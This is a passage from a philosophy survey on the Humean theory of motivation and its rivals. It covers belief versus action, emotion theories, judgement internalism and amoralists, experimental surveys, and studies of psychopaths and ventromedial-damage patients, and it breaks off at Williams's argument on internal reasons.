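Suppose Cassidy hears that there will be an election next month. She registers to vote, concludes that the government will put off an unpopular tax, and starts to fear that the winners will close her local library. She can explain each response by saying "because there is going to be an election", and "because" seems to mean the same thing each time. A single "because" can cover all three responses in one sentence without sounding like a pun, whereas "she took her savings and her fishing rod to the bank" does sound like one, since "bank" has to carry two meanings.

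Gregory (2015), in *Normative reasons as good bases*, thinks that the explanatory, motivating and normative senses of "reason" are connected, unlike the two meanings of "bank". He uses the word "basis" for the ground on which someone acts or believes, and proposes that a normative reason is just a good basis, where "good" means good of its kind, as in "a good knife". For example, if a rope will save your life, that is a good basis for throwing it to you, and if the butler is the registered owner of the murder weapon, that is a good basis for thinking him guilty. If Gregory is right, one account of normative reasons covers both action and belief, but it doesn't follow that bases move people to act in the same way that they move them to believe.

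Using "because" for both actions and beliefs also doesn't show that they come about in the same way, since we use it for ordinary causes too. Hieronymi (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Reason*, points out that one fact, that her office is on the third floor, could be a reason to take the elevator, to feel guilty, or to think she is highly favoured, and could also be the reason it is warm in there. The warmth isn't a response to anything she or anyone else has noticed.

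Blake-Turner suggests a better argument in *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons*. He tickles his niece because her giggle is a delight, believes it will rain because the clouds look ominous, hopes to finish a race in under two hours because that would be a personal record, and gets angry because someone has tracked mud through the house again. In each case we can ask him "Why?" in the sense Elizabeth Anscombe described, which asks for a person's reason, and he can answer. We can't ask a room why it is warm in that sense.

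The responses also tend to change together. If Cassidy learns that the election is next year, she will probably stop filling in the form, give up her conclusion about the tax and feel calmer about the library. A Humean can explain this too, because all three responses depended on her belief that the election was near. So actions, beliefs and emotions have something important in common, but a desire might still have helped to produce only some of them.

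### A desire for the truth

A Humean might say that John has a relevant desire, because he wants to know whether it rained. Believing that it rained would then be a means to what he wants, just as running is a means to catching a flight.

John can't regard believing that it rained as a way of believing the truth unless he already thinks that it rained, or at least that it probably did. But the desire was supposed to explain how he came to think so. The traveller can believe that running will get him to the terminal before he starts to run, so he doesn't have this problem.

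Beliefs also don't respond to desires the way other means to an end usually do. Hieronymi imagines a case where believing the butler guilty is the only way to save your life, perhaps because a mob is demanding convincing testimony and you are a terrible liar. Your desire to live is much stronger than your curiosity about the murder. It would get you to sign a false statement at once, but not to believe it.

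Thomas Kelly's *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003) makes a related criticism of the view that rational belief is a matter of taking the means to one's own goals of having true beliefs and avoiding false ones. Berker (2011), in *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1*, sets out the argument for a class. Evidence seems to give people reasons to believe things whatever their goals are. A defender of the view can reply that it only seems so because everyone wants the truth. Kelly answers that he has no such goal on many subjects, such as whether Bertrand Russell was right-handed. And when he hasn't seen a film, he wants *not* to have true beliefs about how it ends. He can still have excellent evidence in both cases.

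Kelly's argument is about what people have reason to believe, but the film example also applies to motivation. A woman queuing for a thriller overhears somebody say that the sister did it. She believes it immediately, even though she would have paid not to know.

Perhaps she wanted the truth but wanted the suspense more. That would explain her annoyance, but if desires governed belief as Humeans say they govern action, she would have acted on the stronger desire and remained ignorant. Another suggestion is that this truth will help her discover others she cares about. Kelly denies that all his examples are like that, and it would be a strange claim about the ending of a thriller. Some philosophers say that a belief can be assessed by how well it serves the goal of truth even if the believer doesn't have that goal, and others appeal to the aims of a group she belongs to. These proposals may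 help explain why her belief is rational, but a goal she doesn't have can't have moved her to form it.

*Normativity in cases of epistemic indifference* reports that many participants found it hard to accept Kelly's cases as he describes them, though participants generally shared his judgement about what the people in them ought to believe. Some replies in defence of the view he attacks also explained the participants' answers well. The participants' doubts are understandable, since it is hard to imagine being wholly indifferent to a question once somebody has raised it. But the woman in the queue has a definite preference, which the evidence overrides.

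Velleman's idea that belief aims at truth avoids some of these problems. In *Doxastic Deliberation*, Shah and Velleman (2005) observe that believing, assuming and imagining all involve regarding something as true. A child may imagine that there is tea in an empty cup, and a barrister may assume for the sake of argument that a witness is honest. On their view, to think of an attitude as a belief is to think of it as regulated for truth, and as correct if and only if it is true. Velleman allows that this regulation can be intentional, as when a person adds up a column of figures twice because she intends to accept the total only if it is true. Her mind can also regulate what she accepts without any such intention, as presumably happens in the queue.

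Kelly doubts that people inherit the aims of their beliefs. The aim of a heart is to pump blood, but it doesn't follow that anyone who has a heart aims to have one that pumps blood. Humeans also face the problem that a process that keeps beliefs in line with evidence isn't a desire in any sense they need. It didn't make the woman glad to learn the ending, and it didn't depend on her wanting to know. A Humean who explains her belief this way has accepted that, in the right kind of mind, awareness can produce a response without a desire.

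Vermaire (2025), in *Judgment's aimless heart*, goes further and denies that an aim of truth guides inference at all. He accepts that people pursue truth in much of their inquiring and deliberating, but thinks that the inferences that conclude these activities need a different explanation. John might open the curtains to find out whether it rained. Once he sees the wet street, he can believe that it did without doing anything more for the sake of truth.

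### Fear, hope and disappointment

The desire theorist has a much better case with emotions. According to belief-desire theories of emotion, a central group of emotions, those about actual or possible states of affairs, require both a belief and a desire about the same thing. Reisenzein (2012), in *What is an Emotion in the Belief-Desire Theory of Emotion?*, defines several such emotions this way. The table applies his definitions to Cassidy, who wants her library to stay open.

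| What Cassidy feels | What she believes | Is a desire needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Fear that it will close | She is unsure whether it will | Yes |
| Hope that it will stay open | She is unsure whether it will | Yes |
| Disappointment that it is closing | She thought it would stay open, and now believes it won't | Yes |
| Relief that it is staying open | She thought it would close, and now believes it won't | Yes |
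| Surprise that it is closing | She thought it would stay open, and now believes it won't | No |

Cassidy's fear and hope come from the same desire and uncertainty. This seems right, since people who fear one outcome usually hope for the other. The theory also explains why people react differently to the same news. A neighbour who wants the site for a car park will hope for what Cassidy fears and feel relieved when she is disappointed.

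Reisenzein thinks two built-in mechanisms produce these feelings. One compares each new belief with the person's existing desires, and the other with her existing beliefs. When they detect a match or a mismatch, they send signals that she may experience as pleasure, displeasure, surprise or some combination. On his account, the emotion is this signal, and the belief and the desire are its causes. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Maria Miceli accept much of this but think the emotion is a new whole, formed when the belief, the desire and the feeling fuse.

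This disagreement affects whether fear can be a response to a reason. Reisenzein compares the signals to sensations, which don't represent anything as being the case, and suggests that emotions may only appear to be directed at particular objects. If so, Cassidy's beliefs and desires cause her fear, but it is hard to see how the fear could also be a response to a reason, as her registering to vote is. On the fusion theory, her fear at least contains a thought about the library.

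Desires also play a different part in emotion than in action. Cassidy registers because she wants to affect the result and thinks that voting would help, but her fear doesn't depend on her thinking that fear would help to keep the library open. The theory also uses beliefs to explain emotions without explaining what produces the beliefs. Someone who combines it with the Humean theory of action can cite a desire to explain Cassidy's registering and her fear, but not her conclusion about the tax.

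The definition of fear also has awkward results. It requires uncertainty, so a prisoner who is certain that he will be shot at dawn counts as unhappy but not afraid. A tourist on the glass floor of a tower may be certain that the floor will hold and still be terrified. Reisenzein claims to cover only a central group of emotions, and might put the tourist's terror outside it. The prisoner's fear is harder to exclude, because it is plainly about something he thinks will happen.

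Some philosophers instead regard emotions as responses to value. Mary is afraid of a dog because it is dangerous, and danger is a reason to be afraid. On this view, she must first be aware of the danger, and her fear would hardly make sense if the dog didn't seem threatening to her at all. This account fits the sufficiency view well, because it makes fear a response to how things seem. A desire theorist will say that the dog is a threat to Mary only because she doesn't want to be bitten. This objection has some force, since a man may read that a rare beetle is in danger of dying out, fully agree, and feel nothing, apparently because he doesn't care about beetles. If we say that he doesn't really see the danger, then seeing it requires more than knowing about it, and caring is an obvious candidate for what is missing.

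### Treating belief and action differently

A Humean can also accept that John needed no desire and deny that actions are like beliefs in this respect. Setiya (2013), in *Epistemic agency*, argues that people believe things for reasons and change their beliefs over time, but that there is no further sense in which they are active in judgement, inference or belief. Blake-Turner sets out his challenge to the unity of acting and believing for reasons roughly as follows:

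1. To believe something on the basis of a consideration is to believe it and also to believe that the consideration is evidence for it.
2. Nothing more is needed. In particular, the consideration need not have caused the belief.
3. Acting on the basis of a consideration takes more than acting and believing that the consideration supports the action. It does depend on causation.
4. So acting for a reason and believing for a reason have different structures.

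The claim about action rests on the same argument as the case of the rich aunt. Blake-Turner has several good reasons to bring his umbrella, but he brings it only because it complements his outfit. It is natural to say that only this reason caused him to bring it.

Setiya has a more general argument for the same claim. He argues that only a causal theory can explain why certain principles connecting acting for a reason with the agent's state of mind are necessarily true. *Setiya on reasons and causes* replies that nobody has managed to say what the right kind of causation is, so his opponents can conclude instead that some non-causal theory must be able to explain the principles.

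The claim about belief is easier to doubt. It implies that nobody can believe for a reason without the concept of evidence, which will seem too demanding to anyone who thinks that toddlers draw conclusions. The philosopher Ram Neta objects that having this concept already involves being able to move causally from some states of mind to others. Blake-Turner answers on Setiya's behalf that this shows only that John needs a general capacity, not that seeing the wet streets caused him to believe that it rained this time. Neta also offers an account that applies to both action and belief. It describes a state of mind that represents a consideration as justifying a response. A person can be in this state only if she is disposed to let the consideration guide her and that disposition is active. This account would unify action and belief whether or not each instance involves causation.

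Blake-Turner thinks that the argument about the umbrella also works for belief, since people often have more evidence than they rely on. *Epistemic Reasons II* discusses a case of Keith Lehrer's that is a good test. A lawyer's client is accused of eight murders, and there is good evidence that he committed all of them. The lawyer has unshakable faith in his cards, which suggest that the client is innocent of the eighth. He goes back over the evidence and finds decisive proof that the client is innocent of that murder. But if he lost his faith in the cards, his emotions about the case would make him doubt the proof.

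The lawyer believes that his client is innocent of the eighth murder and that the proof is evidence for this. On Setiya's account, that makes the proof his reason. Lehrer also thought it was his reason, because he thought the lawyer *knew* that his client was innocent. Many philosophers disagree, and it seems natural to say that the lawyer has an excellent proof but believes what he does because of the cards. If that is right, something like causation has to determine which consideration is his reason, as it does with the umbrella.

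Causal theories of belief and of action also share a weakness. In an example of John Turri's, Wilt believes that the lettuce has wilted, and a fault in his brain makes this belief sustain his belief that the Patriots will win twelve games this season. The wilted lettuce is not his reason for the prediction, just as Davidson's climber does not let go of the rope for a reason. This shared problem is some evidence that believing for a reason and acting for a reason involve the same relation.

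But even if they do, the Humean can still resist the wet-streets objection. Reasons might cause both beliefs and actions, with a desire among the causes only of actions. Setiya's challenge wouldn't be enough for her either, because he claims that acting for a reason involves causation, not that it involves desire. She needs some ground for expecting desires among the causes of actions but not of beliefs.

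The contrast in direction of fit gives the Humean a principled basis for treating action differently from belief. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, so the wet streets, together with what John knows about streets, can settle whether to believe that it rained. They don't settle whether he should put on his boots or go back to bed. Hieronymi defines a reason as a consideration that bears on a question, and John faces two questions here, whether it rained and whether to go out. The Humean claims that answering the second takes a desire. Her opponents will deny this, and the difference between the questions doesn't prove them wrong.

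### Whether the other views do better

The sufficiency view seems to explain John's belief well, but its defenders have to explain why desires make so much more difference to what people do than to what they believe. If Ronnie and Bradley see the wet street, both will conclude that it rained, even if Ronnie had hoped to walk to the party in his good shoes. But when both hear about the dancing, only Ronnie goes to the party.

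Scanlon replied that Ronnie would enjoy the evening and Bradley wouldn't, so the facts favour different actions for each of them. Another explanation is that practical reasons often leave several options open. A concert and a dinner may be equally worth going to, and a person can do whichever she prefers. But when the evidence is evenly balanced, she can't reasonably believe whichever answer she prefers, and should usually suspend judgement. Both explanations are plausible, but neither covers the case of Katie. Her need is a reason for both men, and it doesn't seem to leave Bradley free to help her or stay in his chair as he prefers.

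Defenders might point out that desires also affect beliefs. A mother may need far more evidence than a jury does before she believes that her son is a thief. But even her friends would probably say that her love was distorting her judgement, whereas nobody thinks that Ronnie's love of dancing distorts his decision to go to the party. So besides showing that desires influence both belief and action, a defender of the sufficiency view has to explain why their influence on action so often seems appropriate.

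Nagel and McDowell accept the easiest explanation, that some actions depend on desires and others don't. But this leaves them with two accounts of action, so they can hardly criticise Humeans for lacking a single account of action and belief. Dancy's pure cognitivism avoids that difficulty, but he has more to explain when people with the same beliefs act differently.

On the general-desire view, Cassidy's responses to the election might all come from a single desire to respond in whatever way there is reason to. This would explain why the woman in the queue believes what she overhears, although she would rather not. It also implies that if the desire weakened, beliefs would suffer along with actions. But a severely depressed man who sees every reason to open his post may be unable to make himself do it, and still be as quick as anyone else to conclude from a wet street that it rained.

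The mob's threat is also a problem for the general-desire theory. The threat seems to count strongly in favour of believing that the butler is guilty, so a desire to respond to reasons of every kind ought to push people towards believing it. Hieronymi would say that the threat bears on whether the belief would be good to have, not on whether the butler did it. A general-desire theorist can adopt this distinction, but then the distinction, rather than the general desire, explains why the threat doesn't produce the belief.

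Velleman gives belief and action separate aims, which handles the case of the depressed man, since one aim could weaken while the other stayed strong. It is less clear what emotions would aim at. Perhaps fear should fit danger as belief should fit the facts, and someone afraid of a harmless slow worm falls short of that standard. But she need not be trying to meet it, and most people would be glad to be less afraid whether or not their fear was fitting. If each kind of response has its own standard and way of meeting it, the general-desire theorist has given up the single desire that was supposed to connect every reason to a response.

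### Evidence that unity is a fair demand

If a single account of motivation in action, belief and emotion reflects more than a preference for tidy theories, it should predict something we wouldn't otherwise expect. A shared word doesn't imply a shared explanation, since we talk of breaking both glasses and promises without expecting one theory to cover both. Newton was right to look for a single explanation of why apples fall and why the moon stays in its orbit, because one law let him calculate both.

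If people who became bad at following evidence also became bad at acting on the reasons they recognised, while still wanting the same things as much as before, this would suggest that both abilities depend on one capacity. The depressed man is some evidence against a shared capacity, because he still responds normally to evidence about the weather. But his case is not a clear test, because depression often changes what people want and can also affect what they believe about themselves.

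The unity objection also predicts, more directly, that an intention can arise in the way John's belief did. We can test this as Roberta's case suggested, by looking for signs that a person already cared before she learned the fact. If careful study always found such signs behind people's intentions but never behind their beliefs about the weather or Russell's hands, we would have good reason to think that action depends on desire in a way that belief doesn't.

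## Cases in which people see a reason and are not moved

Roberta and John both responded to what they learned, but an account of motivation also has to cover people who seem to see a reason as clearly as anyone else and do nothing about it. Philosophers usually discuss these cases as a test of judgement internalism, the thesis that anyone who judges that she ought to act necessarily has some motivation to do so. These cases also test the sufficiency view, because if someone recognises a reason and has no motivation at all to act on it, recognising it wasn't enough to move her.

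### An amoralist, a tired politician and a smoker

Suppose a landlord agrees that it would be wrong to keep a departing tenant's deposit. He can explain why, and he isn't depressed or confused, but he keeps the money without unease. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist. *Moral internalism, amoralist skepticism and the factivity effect* (Shields 2016) quotes David Brink's well-known description of the amoralist as someone who recognises moral considerations and "remains unmoved".

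Externalists about judgement think that the landlord is unusual but possible, and that he lacks a desire most people have. Internalists think nobody could fit the description. They hold that he either is at least slightly motivated to return the money or doesn't really judge that keeping it is wrong.

Even if the landlord is possible, he may not be a counterexample to the sufficiency view. Brink's amoralist grants that there are moral facts but asks why he should care about them, as someone might who doubted that they gave him any reason to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can judge it right to keep a promise without judging that she has a reason to, perhaps because she has never considered how the two are connected. Scanlon's claim is about judgements that one has a reason. To be a problem for Scanlon, the landlord would have to agree that he has a compelling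 reason to return the money and still feel nothing, which is harder to imagine in someone cheerful and clear-headed.

Seeing a reason to act without being moved by it is easier to imagine in someone who is worn out. In *Desiring the Bad* (1979), Michael Stocker describes a politician who cared in his youth about suffering all over the world and worked to relieve it. Now he cares mainly about his family and friends. He knows that he could still help other people, but he no longer wants to. Stocker thought that tiredness, illness or despair could drain people's motivation without changing their view of what is good. In *In the Thick of Moral Motivation*, Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri describe a sandwich shop worker who used to report his hours honestly. After years of rude customers and missed promotions, he still thinks he ought to report them honestly but has no motivation to do so.

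A severely depressed woman may say that she has every reason to phone her sister, and mean it, but feel no inclination to do so. Externalists can accept what she says. An internalist who allows no exceptions has to say that she no longer judges that she ought to phone, even though she reproaches herself for not phoning and would answer questions about what she ought to do just as she did last year.

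Unlike someone who is not moved at all, a man who lights a cigarette against his own judgement feels some pull towards stopping. Externalists and most internalists can accept his case, which would refute only the claim that moral judgement always brings overriding motivation. But defenders of the sufficiency view still have to explain why a reason he considers decisive moves him so little.

### Doubting the judgement

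Internalists can reply that the unmoved person isn't sincere, or doesn't fully make the judgement her words express. As Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues note in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, we tend to doubt people who say that eating meat is wrong but show no inclination to avoid it. R. M. Hare suggested that some people use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense. When the landlord calls keeping the deposit "wrong", he may just mean that it's the sort of thing other people call wrong.

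This probably describes some landlords. But suppose ours thinks that evicting tenants in winter is wrong, although everyone he knows considers it acceptable, and he evicts them anyway. He can't be reporting their opinion. Smith offers internalists a different comparison, with a person blind from birth who learns to apply colour words correctly by using a machine. We might doubt that she has fully mastered those words, even though she never makes a mistake. Similarly, the landlord might apply "wrong" correctly without fully grasping what it means. The comparison shows that using a word reliably doesn't prove mastery of it, but it gives us no independent reason to think that grasping "wrong" requires motivation.

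Of these cases, the depressed woman's judgement is the hardest to doubt. In *Making Moral Judgements*, Millar (2005) tries to keep a necessary link between moral judgement and motivation that allows for people like her. On this account, someone can judge sincerely without being motivated if she holds herself and others to account. The woman does this if she feels guilty about not phoning and would resent her brother for neglecting their sister too. But the link applies to the act of making a moral judgement, and Millar concedes that a person could hold a moral belief without any motivation. This is a large concession for anyone who thinks that awareness moves people by itself, because on that view the belief should be enough to motivate.

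### Restricting the claim to rational or normal people

Many internalists instead accept that the depressed woman makes the judgement, and restrict their thesis. According to conditional internalism, anyone who judges that she ought to act has some motivation to do so if she meets a further condition. Smith takes the condition to be practical rationality, while others, such as Simon Blackburn, take it to be roughly psychological normality. The depressed woman is then not a counterexample, because depression can prevent someone from meeting either condition.

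Restricting internalism to normal people makes it more plausible but much weaker. On the original thesis, motivation seemed to be built into moral judgement. On the restricted one, a person can make exactly the same judgement without any motivation, so the judgement needs help from whatever she has lost. An externalist like Svavarsdóttir could agree that normal people have some motivation to do what they judge right, because she thinks that normal people want to be moral. The two sides would still disagree about whether this motivation follows from the nature of moral judgement. But if wanting to be moral is part of being normal, it is hard to see how that disagreement matters for explaining what moves a normal person.

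The restriction also makes internalism a less useful premise for non-cognitivists. If judging that one ought to phone is the same thing as desiring to phone, it is hard to see how depression could remove all the motivation and leave the judgement. Brink has argued that some forms of conditional internalism are incompatible with non-cognitivism for this sort of reason, though several non-cognitivists disagree.

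Internalists must also say what the condition is. Strandberg and Björklund, in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, point out that it must exclude every state that can stop a judgement from motivating someone, and no others. The usual candidates include addiction, compulsion, apathy, depression and psychopathy, which have little else in common. An internalist could define the condition as the absence of anything that prevents judgements from motivating, but then the thesis would be only that judgements motivate people unless something stops them. The same is true of almost anything, and externalists can accept it.

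A conditional internalist must also say that the landlord is irrational or abnormal. But the landlord, like the man who saves for his retirement and ignores his neighbours, may show no other sign of irrationality.

Depression may not be a good example. Michael Cholbi argues from empirical studies that it typically doesn't remove people's motivation to do what they think right. Strandberg and Björklund reply that this doesn't matter to a thesis about concepts, because we can still ask what we would say about a depressed person who had lost that motivation. The reply is a fair defence of their own argument, but what depression actually does matters for the motivation problem, and Cholbi's evidence suggests that philosophers have sometimes relied on a caricature of it.

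### What ordinary people say about the cases

Internalists and externalists both appeal to what we would naturally say about an unmoved person, but they disagree about what that is. In a survey of 102 specialists in the nature of morality, 45 accepted or leaned towards internalism and 37 accepted or leaned towards externalism. Philosophers' theories may also influence their judgements about these cases, so some philosophers have put the cases to people without a theory to defend.

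Shaun Nichols published the first of these studies in 2002. He told 26 undergraduates about John, a psychopathic criminal who has hurt and killed people for money. John says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Of the undergraduates, 85 per cent said that John really understands that hurting others is wrong. Nichols concluded that ordinary thinking counts against Smith's internalism. But as Richard Joyce pointed out, the story doesn't establish that John is practically rational. It also doesn't rule out that John is slightly reluctant to hurt people.

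In 2013, Strandberg and Björklund published a larger study of 176 people, nearly all students. None had taken a course that covered internalism. Everyone read six short stories, most of them about Anna, who watches a television programme about famine and is "not motivated at all, not to any extent" to give money. The stories gave different information about her state of mind. After each one, participants said whether it *could* be the case that Anna thinks she is morally required to give.

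In *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues first repeated Nichols's study word for word with 93 people recruited online. Only 48 per cent said that John understands, so Nichols's striking figure doesn't seem to be robust. They then wrote a milder story. Anna can choose either of two identical phones at the same price, and if she takes the left one, 20 dollars will go to starving children. She classifies not taking it as "morally wrong" but has no impulse to take it. Some participants were asked whether she *believes* that not choosing the left phone is wrong, and others whether she *understands* that it is. The table gives the percentage who said yes in each study.

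| What the story says about Anna | Could think she is required to give (2013) | Believes it is wrong (2015) | Understands it is wrong (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation of her indifference | 76% | 36% | 55% |
| She is mentally healthy | 79% | – | – |
| She is apathetic or listless | 60% | 70% | 81% |
| She is depressed | 79% | – | – |
| She is a psychopath, or lacks empathy | 42% | 46% | 76% |
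| She feels torn but takes the phone she prefers | – | 80% | 85% |

The last row describes a weak-willed Anna, who prefers the black phone even when the donation comes with the white one, and later feels guilty. Most people credit her with the moral belief, which also suggests that people who read the longer stories weren't answering at random.

The other rows are harder to reconcile. In the 2013 study, people were at least as willing to credit a healthy Anna with the judgement as an apathetic or depressed one, the opposite of what conditional internalism predicts. In the 2015 studies, they credited her with the belief much more readily when listlessness explained her indifference than when nothing did. Björnsson and colleagues suggest that people assume by default that moral judgements come with motivation, and make exceptions when they can see what is blocking it. This fits conditional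 internalism fairly well. But the groups who read about the listless Anna and the Anna whose indifference was unexplained had only about 40 people each, and the difference between the psychopathic Anna and the unexplained one on the "believes" question was not statistically significant.

Differences in wording may account for some of the conflict. Readers can easily answer yes to "Could it be the case?" because they can supply their own story about why Anna isn't moved. Björnsson and colleagues also worry that some people take "could" as a question about how likely something is. Their own wording, however, says that Anna "classifies" acts as "morally wrong", with quotation marks, which may encourage readers to think that she is only applying a label.

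Björnsson and colleagues tested whether people credit someone with a moral belief when she merely repeats what others think. In another version of the story, Anna calls acts wrong only because most people in her society do, and 45 per cent still said she believes it is wrong not to choose the left phone. The figure for the psychopath was almost the same, so Björnsson and colleagues conclude that a yes to "believes" is weak evidence for externalism. But when the question was whether Anna *herself thinks* it is wrong, 49 per cent said yes for the psychopath and only 20 per cent for the Anna who follows other people's usage. So people seem to distinguish someone who makes a moral judgement and doesn't care from someone who merely repeats one, and about half accept that the psychopath makes a moral judgement.

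The gap between "understands" and "believes" is also puzzling, because philosophers generally hold that anyone who knows something believes it. Drawing on three further studies, Shields argues that the gap probably isn't an accident of the experiments. "Understands", unlike "believes", implies that the judgement is true, and people lean towards externalism when the word is "understands" and towards internalism when it is "believes". If that is right, some of the disagreement between philosophers may come from which verb they use to describe their amoralists.

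Buckwalter and Turri think that "belief" has two meanings. A thin belief is just stored information, while a thick belief also involves some emotional endorsement or readiness to act. In earlier research by another team, people read about Karen, whose parents taught her that the sun goes round the earth. She still holds this view but gives the correct answer in her physics exam. Nearly half of the participants said that Karen *knows* that the earth goes round the sun but doesn't *believe* it. Buckwalter and Turri report that people's answers about unmoved agents depend on which kind of belief the question suggests. They base this on four experiments, the first adapted from Stocker's politician. They conclude that internalism is true of thick belief and externalism of thin belief, so the two sides have been arguing about the meaning of "belief".

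This is a plausible diagnosis of many arguments about amoralists, but it doesn't solve the motivation problem. If a thick belief includes a readiness to act, people with thick beliefs will of course have some motivation. That doesn't explain how a person who has stored the information that Katie needs help comes to believe it in the thick sense, or whether this takes a desire.

We can learn from surveys what people are willing to call a moral judgement, but not whether anybody is in the state that the stories describe, or what motivates people when they are motivated.

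### Whether psychopaths understand morality

Psychopaths are the most familiar candidates for real amoralists. Most participants in the 2013 study denied that a psychopathic Anna could think she was required to give. Strandberg and Björklund doubt that her lack of motivation was the reason, since the same people were usually willing to say that a healthy but unmoved Anna thought so. They suggest instead that many people think psychopaths can't make moral judgements at all.

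Some psychological research supports this. Young children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. They say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another child would still be wrong. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other inmates of secure hospitals and found that the psychopaths did not draw this distinction. Oddly, they treated conventional rules as moral ones. Blair suggested that they may have wanted to show how seriously they now took the rules.

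Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) gave 109 prisoners, whose psychopathy scores varied, a list of acts and told them that half were morally wrong even without a rule against them. The prisoners had to say which ones, so they couldn't make themselves look good by condemning everything. Overall psychopathy scores didn't predict accuracy, though scores on some components of psychopathy did. This undermines the claim that psychopaths can't tell moral wrongs from other kinds. But a prisoner could sort the list correctly just by knowing what others condemn, so an internalist can still say that the prisoners used "wrong" only in this "inverted commas" sense.

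If psychopaths do make sincere moral judgements but feel no pull from them, then internalism without exceptions is false. A conditional internalist could reply that psychopaths aren't fully rational or normal, and there is some evidence for this besides their indifference to morality. Clinicians describe many psychopaths as impulsive and bad at planning, which often leads them to neglect their own future interests as well as other people's.

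### Patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex

People with certain brain injuries may be better evidence, because they learned about morality in the usual way before they were injured. Adults with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, often keep their intelligence, memory and language but start to make disastrous decisions. Antonio Damasio and his colleagues called the condition "acquired sociopathy". Their best-known patient, EVR, had been a successful professional and a good husband. After surgeons removed a tumour, he lost his job, his savings and his marriage, but he still did well on tests of reasoning about moral dilemmas.

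The philosopher Adina Roskies made these patients central to the debate in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003). Her paper presents internalists with a dilemma. If they qualify their thesis enough to make it safe, it is too weak to be interesting, and if they don't, the patients show that it is false. The argument against the stronger thesis runs:

1. The patients sincerely judge that some acts are right and others wrong.
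2. They have no motivation that corresponds to these judgements.
3. So moral judgement doesn't necessarily bring motivation.

The second premise relies partly on measurements of skin conductance. People sweat slightly more when something affects them emotionally, and electrodes on the hand can detect this. In a study that Damasio and his colleagues published in 1990, patients with ventromedial damage and severe problems in their social lives showed little or no response to disturbing pictures, such as scenes of disaster or mutilation, although they still responded normally to a sudden loud noise. People without this damage responded clearly to the same pictures.

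But skin conductance measures arousal, not motivation, and a woman who calmly returns a library book because she ought to may show no more arousal than one who leaves the book at home. The measurements also came from people looking at photographs, who had nothing to decide and no way to help the people pictured. When the researchers asked the patients to comment on what they saw, their skin conductance responses were much closer to normal. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett and the psychologist Cordelia Fine argue on grounds like these that the patients may have some moral motivation after all. The patients' chaotic lives are better evidence for the second premise, but a person can behave badly and still have some weak motivation to behave well.

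Others question the first premise. Cholbi accepts that the patients reason normally about morality and understand moral concepts, but denies that this shows they have moral beliefs. A person can reason that *if* enslaving people is wrong then so is selling them, without believing either is wrong. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, replies that hypothetical reasoning alone can't explain the patients' answers. When asked whether it is wrong to sell human beings, they say yes, as other people do. To answer this way, they need a view about whether slavery is wrong, not just about what would follow if it were.

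Cholbi also thinks the patients' feelings and conduct may count against what they say. As Roskies reconstructs his argument, having a belief requires behaving as people with that belief characteristically do. People who think an act right are characteristically motivated to do it, so someone who isn't motivated doesn't think it right. If "characteristically" means "always", the argument assumes the internalism it is meant to defend. If it means "usually", the patients may be exceptions. This is a good reply to anyone whose only reason for denying that the patients have moral beliefs is that they are unmoved.

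Finally, Cholbi argues that because the patients are poor at interpreting other people's beliefs, they may also be wrong about their own. Roskies replies that people can attribute beliefs to themselves without being very good at attributing them to others. For example, Fermat could know that he believed his last theorem, although he would have had no justification for attributing that belief to anyone else.

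A more promising objection is that the patients' judgements are the wrong kind to test internalism. Judging that lying to one's wife is wrong is different from concluding, in the middle of a conversation with her, that one must now tell her about the money. Kennett and Fine think that internalism is about the second kind of judgement, which the laboratory tests barely assess. Damasio reports that EVR, after listing many sensible solutions to a problem, remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. If he never concluded what he ought to do, his inaction is no evidence about whether such a conclusion would have moved him. Roskies's evidence therefore shows that people can retain general moral knowledge without its usual influence on their conduct, but it doesn't refute every interesting form of internalism.

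### What the unmoved person lacks

Roskies suggests that people need the ventromedial cortex to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them, and that the cortex is also part of a pathway through which moral thinking normally activates the brain systems for emotion and motivation. Damage in adulthood would cut this pathway but leave moral beliefs in place, much as damage to the hippocampus prevents people from forming new memories but lets them keep old ones. This would also explain why people who suffer the damage very early in life fail to learn morality properly.

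If Roskies is right, moral belief doesn't move people unless the pathway is working. This doesn't show that belief needs a desire in order to motivate, because a pathway isn't a desire. A defender of the sufficiency view can treat the pathway as an enabling condition, like the oxygen that a match needs, and say that the belief moves people whose brains are intact. A Humean can say that the pathway connects the belief to desires that the patient still has or used to have. Both would expect the patient to lose the response when the pathway is cut.

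Another experiment with the same kind of patient is also a problem for Humeans. Antoine Bechara and colleagues (1997) asked ten healthy people and six patients with ventromedial damage to pick cards from four decks to win play money. Two of the decks gave large wins but even larger losses over time. Three of the patients worked out which decks were bad and could say so, but continued to choose badly. They presumably wanted to win and believed that choosing from the other decks was the way to do it. If so, a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it were not enough to make them choose well either.

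A Humean might answer that the large wins were more vivid to the patients than the slow losses and so strengthened their desire for the bad decks. That may well be right, and researchers could test it by making the losses more vivid. A defender of the sufficiency view could say that the patients had lost a general ability to respond to the reasons they recognised.

Bradley's case suggested that one way to decide between these explanations is to check whether the failures spread to other parts of a person's life. EVR's did, since he ruined his own prospects as well as his marriage. This looks more like the loss of a general ability than the loss of a particular desire, though it could also result from losing a general desire to act on reasons.

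## Whether reasons themselves depend on what can move the agent

According to the Humean theory of reasons, the landlord who keeps his tenant's deposit without unease has no reason to return it if returning it would serve nothing he cares about. The theory holds that a person has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve a desire she has, and that this desire is the source of the reason. It is the best-known form of reasons internalism. It differs from the Humean theory of motivation, which concerns what moves people rather than what they have reason to do, but philosophers have often tried to derive one theory from the other.

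### From what moves people to what they have reason to do

The usual derivation comes from Bernard Williams's paper *Internal and External Reasons*. On the standard reading, he argues as follows:

1. A fact is a reason for someone to act only if it could motivate her to act.
2. It could motivate her only if she has a desire that could produce the motivation.
3. So a fact is a reason for her to act only if she has such a desire.

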